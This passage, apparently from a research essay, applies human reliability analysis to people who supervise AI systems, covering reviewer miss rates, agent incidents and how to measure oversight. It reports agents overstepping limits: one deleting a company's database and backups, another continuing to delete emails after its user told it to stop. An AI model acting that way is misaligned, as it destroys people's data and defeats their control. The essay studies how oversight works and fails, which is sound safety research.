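OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test required a function called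 "get_annotation", a name that was not in the bug report. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not requested in the bug report. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the 362 problems it did not audit were all sound, the overall rate would be 82 in 500, or 16%.

The developers' tests suited their original purpose and became unfair only when someone reused them with an incomplete description, so none of these flaws is an annotator's slip. But the engineers who screened the problems in 2024 were supposed to remove such cases, so the 82 are omissions on their part. The screening missed at least 6% of the flawed problems (82 of 1,281), even if all 1,199 problems left out of the benchmark were flawed. The real miss rate could be much higher. A narrow test can look reasonable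 until someone writes a different correct fix, and the later audit started from a strong model's repeated failures, a clue that the screeners lacked.

The flaws also favoured models trained on the original fix, which could pass tests that were nearly impossible to pass by skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's release notes. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the *SWE-bench Verified* page where it tracks models' scores.

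### Predicting which labels are wrong

The Apple study covered 42,611 ratings by 751 annotators, who judged how well a search result matched a query in a music, video or app service. The annotators used a five-point scale from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". For the query "Master of Puppets", the Metallica song of that name would be "Perfect" and a Taylor Swift song "Unacceptable". Experts who had helped develop the guidelines then audited the ratings. They counted a rating as an error if it broke the guidelines, so a rating that followed a bad guideline counted as correct.

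The researchers trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong. They measured its accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong rating than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Data used for training | AUC on music | AUC on apps | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|---|
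| The same product | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All three products | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| One of the other products | 0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.61–0.62 |

A single model trained on all three products did about as well as three separate ones. This doesn't show that the same conditions cause errors to the same degree in every product, because the shared model's inputs included the name of the rating task, which let it learn different patterns for different products. Feature importance was also only weakly correlated across the three separate models (0.26 to 0.40).

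Some of the features resemble HRA's performance shaping factors. Each weight below is the average amount by which a feature moved the shared model's predictions, on the model's own scale.

| Feature | Weight | Closest factor in SPAR-H |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's error rate over the past 28 days | 0.15 | None |
| The rating the annotator gave | 0.12 | None |
| Country | 0.11 | None |
| Time since the annotator joined | 0.10 | Experience and training |
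| Type of query | 0.10 | Complexity |
| Time spent on the rating | 0.09 | Available time |
| Time since the session began | 0.03 | Fitness for duty |

The most useful predictor, the annotator's own record, has no equivalent in SPAR-H, which describes working conditions rather than individuals. A poor record may still reflect those conditions, for example if one annotator keeps getting ambiguous queries. Available time also matches only loosely, because SPAR-H considers how much time a person has, whereas Apple recorded how much they took. A rating may be slow because the annotator is careful or because the query is hard.

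The table omits two other SPAR-H factors, procedures and ergonomics. If all annotators on a product use the same guidelines and software, these factors cannot explain why one rating is wrong and another right, even if a confusing guideline causes many of the errors. An HRA analyst would have to look for such causes by examining the work itself.

Time since the session began had a low weight, which is consistent with HEART's small multiplier for repetitive work. For video ratings, however, it was one of the stronger predictors.

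The study is less useful as a source of error probabilities. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* reports an overall error rate of about 10%, but its other results imply a much higher rate. On the music test set, the model classified 71% of ratings correctly and flagged 68% of the errors, and 56% of the ratings it flagged were wrong. These three figures are consistent only if about 34% of the ratings were wrong. The same calculation gives 43% for apps and 42% for video. The test set may have contained an unusually large share of errors, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

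Even a moderately accurate model can save auditors a lot of work. To find 80% of the errors in the music ratings, they would have to check about 5,000 ratings in random order, but only about 3,000 if they started with those the model ranked as riskiest. However, a company that audited only the riskiest ratings would overestimate its annotators' HEP, because those ratings contain more errors than usual. It would also need to audit a random sample.

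### How experienced users watch an agent

People who supervise an agent can often choose how closely to watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to show how this choice changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half last less than about 45 seconds.

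Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate alone isn't enough to confirm it. New users can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

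Users often interrupt AI agents for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had an AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

An interruption rate, like an approval rate, can't show how many errors users missed, because the records don't show how many turns needed an interruption. In Anthropic's later test with planted commands, testers stopped only 13.6% of them. This is better evidence of how often people catch errors, though the test covered approvals rather than interruptions.

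### When a person could not have stopped the system

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public collections of reported AI failures. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They found 12 kinds of failure, three of which are especially relevant to supervisors. One incident could involve several kinds.

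| Kind of failure | Incidents | Agent was leading the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 152 | 38 | An agent wrote a login check that let in the wrong people, and more than 170 apps launched with it |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| Someone tried to take back control and failed | 42 | 17 | An agent kept deleting a user's emails after she repeatedly told it to stop |

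When an error goes unnoticed, the supervisor may have omitted a check. The consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that contained invented academic references, which an outside academic discovered after publication. Deloitte's staff could have looked them up. In other cases, the supervisor may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

In the nine-second deletion, by contrast, hardly anyone could have reacted in time. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA would put both the chance of running out of time and the HEP close to 1, however skilled the supervisor. Training the supervisor to react faster would achieve very little, so the remedy would be to change the agent's permissions or make it wait for approval.

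In the email case, the user noticed the problem and told the agent to stop, as a supervisor should, but the command from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. An HRA analyst would class this as a failed control, like a valve that doesn't respond to its switch, and not as a human error.

Recording all three as failures of human oversight can put the blame on the wrong person. Passi and Singh warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies often rely on users as the safety mechanism without giving them the knowledge, visibility and control they need, and that users may then take the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

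### The Tempe crash

A full investigation can separate a supervisor's failure from a system's, but press reports seldom contain enough detail to do so. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the driver. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

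| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, but its design delays any braking for one second | Still looking down |
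| About 1 | Still not braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

The alert came far too late to help, but the driver could have seen the pedestrian without it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. This driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so the case involved a violation as well as a failure to notice the pedestrian.

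The investigators also asked what had made the violation easy. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. A second operator could have spotted the pedestrian or objected to the phone. The driver also had to record unusual events, which had been the second operator's job. Managers rarely watched the video they had of their drivers, although they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule over about ten months. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager.

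Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Much like an HFACS analysis, the inquiry moved from the driver's unsafe act to her supervision and the organisation.

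The NTSB still named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB should not have made the driver the main cause, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips. The NTSB also concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But wandering attention doesn't fully explain the driver's decision to stream a television show for the whole trip.

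Uber could reduce the risk without deciding who was most to blame. It brought back the second operator, left the car's factory automatic braking switched on, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Why incidents do not give an error probability

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Estimating a safety driver's HEP requires knowing how many of those trips would have ended in a collision without the driver's help. If 500 would have, and drivers failed only this once, the HEP was 1/500, or 0.002. If only ten would have, it was 0.1. Dividing one death by all 50,000 trips gives 0.00002, which is too low because most of the trips did not need the driver to prevent a collision. The NTSB's detailed report on the crash does not say how many did.

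Public collections of incidents don't even include the number of trips. In Wang and colleagues' data, nobody noticed the error in time in 152 of 695 incidents (22%). This is a share of reported failures, not the chance that a supervisor misses an error, because there is usually nothing to report when a supervisor catches an error before it does harm. A company with ten incidents could have supervisors who missed ten of 20 dangerous actions or ten of 20,000.

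The counts can't show which kind of failure is most common either. Wang and colleagues caution that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents in all.

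Wang and colleagues recommend that the collections record how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, and whether anyone could undo the result. These details would make it easier to tell a supervisor's failure from a system that left no time to act, but the records would still not show how many chances supervisors had to fail. A company could estimate that number by having experts recheck a random sample of everything its supervisors saw, including the actions they let pass. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the sample would need about 10,000 actions to include ten chances for a supervisor to fail.

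## Whether published error rates hold for AI oversight

An analyst who uses HEART's published error rates to estimate how often a reviewer will approve a damaging command also assumes that reviewers make the kinds of error already described in HRA, that the same conditions make those errors more likely, and that each condition has about the same effect as in other work. The kinds of error and the conditions behind them carry over fairly well to AI oversight. The size of each condition's effect carries over less well, and there is little reason to trust the absolute rates.

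### The case for borrowing

The main argument for applying published error rates to AI oversight is that people have the same limits in every job. A person can keep only a few things in mind, whether in a cockpit, in a control room or at a labelling tool. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra pooled error data for the NRC on this basis in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, and the NRC used the results to set the rates in IDHEAS-ECA. They drew on records from nuclear plants, simulators and other industries, as well as laboratory experiments, expert judgement, and statistics on which causes are most common in accidents.

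To make these sources comparable, Xing and colleagues describe each task by the mental functions it requires and each setting by its conditions. One entry comes from Prinzo and colleagues' study of pilots reading back instructions from air traffic controllers. The pilot listens, holds the message in memory and repeats it, with no time limit. Xing and colleagues classed a wrong read-back as a failure of understanding, because the pilot must identify all the key items and relate them to one another. They classed the number of key items as a form of task complexity. They also noted that nobody else checked the pilot's work and that the recordings mixed normal and emergency flights, so other conditions may have affected the rates.

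| Key items in one message | Read-back errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 15 | 23% |
| 17 | 32% |
| More than 20 | More than 50% |

An analyst could apply the entry to an annotator who must remember a guideline with 15 exceptions. But the annotator can usually reread the guideline, while the pilot heard the message once. Both tasks would count as equally complex, so the analyst would have to notice this difference.

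These figures come from a draft, which includes a warning that nobody had independently verified the entries. The warning seems justified, because elsewhere in the draft the same pilots' error rate is about 30% for 12 items, roughly twice the rate one would expect from the table. The NRC issued a final version in January 2025 and a handbook on its verification that July.

Verification can't remove every problem with borrowed data. Xing and colleagues point out that one panel of nuclear experts assumed operators would follow procedures and make the correct diagnosis whenever they had the right information. That assumption may be wrong outside a control room, and it would be a poor one for someone approving commands late in a long session.

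### The case against borrowing

Skogstad and colleagues describe three challenges in applying traditional HRA to systems that contain AI. The first is how to include the AI in the calculation, because HRA methods have fixed lists of task types and conditions, and AI is not on them. An analyst could count a misleading AI system under ergonomics, complexity, training or even teamwork, but the people who set the values for those conditions did not have AI in mind. At Halden, two teams using SPAR-H reached different estimates partly because they counted misleading instruments under different headings, and AI would give analysts more such choices.

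The second challenge is that AI changes the person's job. As a system improves, people may rely on it more, lose their skills and become bored. They then gradually become less likely to step in, so an error rate measured in the first month may be wrong by the twelfth. Automation can also add work. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger has said that a late runway change now means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could once have worked it out faster alone.

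The third challenge is indirect effects, which are hard to turn into multipliers. Staff need new training whenever the AI changes, and automation can lower the status of a profession, which may affect how people work.

Skogstad and colleagues allow that the old methods may still be useful. They point out that analysts have used THERP in many industries and with much newer technology than a 1983 control room had. They would prefer new task types and conditions designed for AI if analysts keep using traditional HRA.

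Bye shares some of these concerns. He asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand will be able to review it. But he thinks HRA methods that start from the person will still apply, because the person's role matters more than whether the machine runs on AI or on ordinary automation. This is a good reason to borrow the kinds of error and the list of conditions, but not the numbers, which Bye does not test.

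Bye is also writing about reactors, where operators can usually tell eventually from the state of the plant whether they were right. People who oversee AI may never find out whether their judgements were correct. Bowkis and colleagues discuss research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned from a set of honesty tests about whether a model is safe.

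A supervised AI model can also change much faster than a power station, because its developer can replace it overnight. If training has removed mainly the mistakes reviewers notice, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a miss rate measured on the old model will be too low for the new one.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI outputs to share more errors than people's work does, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data. If ten AI-written studies all conclude that a new model is safe but rely on the same wrong assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. HRA's concept for this is dependence, but analysts using THERP judge dependence by how close two tasks are in time, place and purpose. Two copies of a model working a month apart in different countries would seem nearly independent by time and place, yet could make identical mistakes.

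### Kinds of error and the conditions behind them

Analysts have already applied HRA's error classes from one industry to another. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, applies an HRA method called Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A faulty sensor had caused the Boeing 737 MAX's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Phoenix takes its classes of failure from an NRC database of simulator results, yet seven of them covered 13 ways in which the pilots failed or could have failed. For example, the pilots never switched off the automatic throttle, which counts as "no action taken". Another researcher had added that class to separate actions that people never take from those they take too late, so analysts can extend the list.

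Jafarli and Al-Douri also borrowed probabilities. They put the chance of a pilot handling the control column wrongly at 0.00029, rising to 0.0008 under high stress and with poor attention. They did not compare these figures with how often pilots make the error, and one crash could not show whether they are right.

The classes should suit AI oversight about as well, except where people disagree about the right answer.

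Some of the conditions seem to carry over too. *Habituation*, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly, is a familiar problem among people who work with alarms. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Habituation would produce this pattern, but experienced reviewers might also have learned which changes they could safely trust. The study did not plant errors to test whether reviewers were missing more of them.

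People who understand the risks of AI agents may not supervise them more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but those who knew of more incidents were not more careful about approving an agent's actions. For six of seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and developers in safety-critical work may be more willing to admit lapses.

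The standard lists of conditions also have gaps. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five weaknesses in human supervision of AI. HRA has long covered two of them, limited attention and lack of expertise, and covers a third, biased judgement, to some extent. It has much less on conflicts between people's values, or on people's limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise.

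### Why reliable AI makes checking more expensive

SPAR-H's eight factors do not include pay, which could matter a great deal when people check work that is nearly always right. Knowledge at Wharton summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which keeping people vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

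In the model, an AI system gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and a worker can either check the answer or pass it on unread. Suppose that checking catches 80% of the errors and takes effort that the worker values at 10 cents. The employer pays a reward R for each correct answer. Checking earns the worker more only if the AI was wrong and the worker notices, so it raises the expected pay by R × p × 0.8. A worker who cares only about money will check if this is more than 10 cents, which means that

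R > 0.10 / (0.8 × p)

| AI's error rate | Reward needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 |
| 1% | $12.50 |
| 0.1% | $125 |

The employer has to pay the reward on nearly every item, because nearly every answer is correct. Paying only for a random sample of answers doesn't help, because most of the sampled answers would have been right anyway and the worker still gains little by checking.

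Yin and colleagues prove that the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p when pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is risk-neutral. They also prove that the cost grows without limit under every other scheme that bases pay only on accuracy. But for a risk-neutral worker, their lower bound for these other schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. A well-designed payment scheme might therefore avoid much of the hundredfold rise in the table.

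Their own remedy is to plant errors in the AI's answers and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. If 5% of items contain a planted error, the bonus has to exceed 0.10 / (0.8 × 0.05), or $2.50, however reliable the AI is. The employer would pay it on about 4% of items, which adds an average of 10 cents to the cost of every item. The scheme fails if workers can tell planted errors from ordinary output. Bye suggests that a language model could similarly give control room operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert, though he calls this a wild idea.

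Real workers also have professional pride and fear causing harm, so they may check more than the model predicts. They may also respond less to money. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment on people who work with AI advice, bonuses that changed with the situation improved the results, but participants completed fewer tasks. Such bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were. Bonuses made no measurable difference in Recchia and colleagues' studies. The model is still a useful warning to analysts that two teams with the same training and software could have very different error rates if only one gains anything by finding a fault.

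### The size of each effect

A condition that also applies to AI oversight may have a different multiplier there. One entry in IDHEAS-DATA comes from an experiment by Altmann and colleagues, who interrupted people as they worked through a memorised series of steps on a computer. After a 22-second interruption, people lost their place 14% of the time, compared with 2% without an interruption. Their rate of other errors stayed at 2%. The interruption therefore had a multiplier of 7 for losing one's place and 1 for other errors. Interruptions might badly affect an annotator who works through a long checklist but hardly affect one who makes a single quick judgement about each post.

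Multipliers also tend to shrink as errors become more common. Xing and colleagues cite a study of drivers by Patten and colleagues:

| | Experienced drivers | Inexperienced drivers | Multiplier for inexperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 12% | 21% | 1.75 |
| Complex task | 25% | 32% | 1.28 |

The Claude Code test has the same problem in an extreme form. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 95% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The miss rate rose by a factor of 1.14, close to HEART's multiplier of 1.1 for the first half hour of repetitive work. This match is weak evidence for HEART, because a miss rate of 83% can rise by a factor of only about 1.2 before it reaches 100%, so any condition that raised it would have seemed to have a small effect.

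| Measure | Early in the session | After 50 or more requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 83% | 95% | 1.14 times as many |
| Caught | 17% | 5% | Less than a third as many |
| Odds of a miss | 4.9 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 3.9 times as high |

The choice of measure matters if an analyst applies the result to a better team. Suppose a team misses 1% of dangerous commands early in a session. Multiplying the miss rate by 1.14 gives 1.1% later on, but multiplying the odds by 3.9 gives 3.8%. Odds have no upper limit, so they are the safer measure to apply to another team. Even so, the test doesn't show that the odds would rise by the same factor in a team that started out more careful. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group, so nobody can calculate how uncertain the 1.14 is.

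### The absolute probabilities

Error rates vary widely even within one industry. Xing and colleagues cite maintenance work in German nuclear plants, where staff made an error once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker, once in 33 when connecting a test cable, and once in seven when transporting fuel assemblies. An analyst who chose the wrong one of these tasks as the closest match for a new task could misjudge its error rate by a factor of 70.

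HEART gave a miss rate of 27% for our invented reviewer and SPAR-H gave 10%, but Anthropic's testers missed 86%. With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way.

HEART can also produce the observed rate, so this does not prove it wrong. An analyst could call the work a complex task, with a generic rate of 0.16, and judge that 44% of the full effect of time shortage applies. The multiplier is then (11 − 1) × 0.44 + 1 = 5.4, and the HEP is 0.16 × 5.4, or 86%. Both choices would be easy to defend after seeing the result. A fair test would need several analysts to predict the miss rates for several tasks before anyone measured them, as the teams at Halden did.

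The observed 86% may not apply to other reviewers either. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, from scalex.dev, describes an online game in which players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed about one threat in three, which is much closer to HEART's estimate. The game is weak evidence, because players chose to take part and could play again. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they also knew they were looking for dangerous commands. An engineer protecting a real customer database has more to lose than either group, but probably sees far fewer dangerous commands than the players.

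### Measuring the error rate on the job

A company that needs a reliable error rate can measure its own reviewers. It first has to define the error. For a reviewer of our coding agent, this might be approving a command that deletes or exposes customer data when nobody asked for it.

The company then plants commands of this kind. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing past AI errors that people corrected. Past errors look more natural, but because somebody caught them, a test that relied on them would make reviewers seem better than they are. The company should add errors that reviewers missed and that were discovered only later, in audits or after something went wrong.

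Planting test items is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using substitute tasks with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts a question that an expert can easily settle, or use a finished research project whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. The resulting error rate would still come from a different task, but one much closer to the real task than any in a control room.

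The more errors the company plants, the more precisely it can estimate how often reviewers miss them. Suppose reviewers catch all of the first 100. If their true miss rate were *h*, the chance of this would be (1 − h)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *h* is about 0.03. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3%. If 1,000 dangerous commands came up in a year, reviewers could still approve around 30 of them.

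Small tests are even less informative when reviewers miss some of the errors. If they miss 5 out of 20, the 95% range for the miss rate is about 9% to 49%, compared with about 19% to 32% if they miss 50 out of 200. The company will also want separate rates for different conditions, such as short and long sessions or familiar and unfamiliar code. Dividing 200 planted errors among four combinations of conditions leaves 50 for each, and 13 misses out of 50 gives a range of about 15% to 40%. These ranges assume independent trials. A hundred trials with one reviewer would reveal little about the rest of the team.

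Collecting enough trials can take a long time. Suppose ten reviewers each see 300 commands a day. If one command in 1,000 is a planted error, the team will see three planted errors a day and need about 33 working days to see 100. At one in 100, the team would need less than four days, but people are less likely to miss errors when errors are common, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

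Published rates are most useful before the company has any results of its own. It could start with HEART's 27% and give it the weight of ten trials, as if reviewers had already missed 2.7 commands out of 10. If they then missed 40 of the first 50 planted errors, the new estimate would be (2.7 + 40) / (10 + 50), or 71%, and HEART's rate would have little influence on it.

The company should repeat the test whenever the model changes, and after any major change to the software, workload or pay. With 100 planted errors before an update and 100 after it, a rise in the miss rate from 27% to 44% would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise to 35% easily could be. The company also needs to change the planted errors. If the new model no longer makes the old model's mistakes, reviewers could do well on a test built from those mistakes and still miss the new ones.
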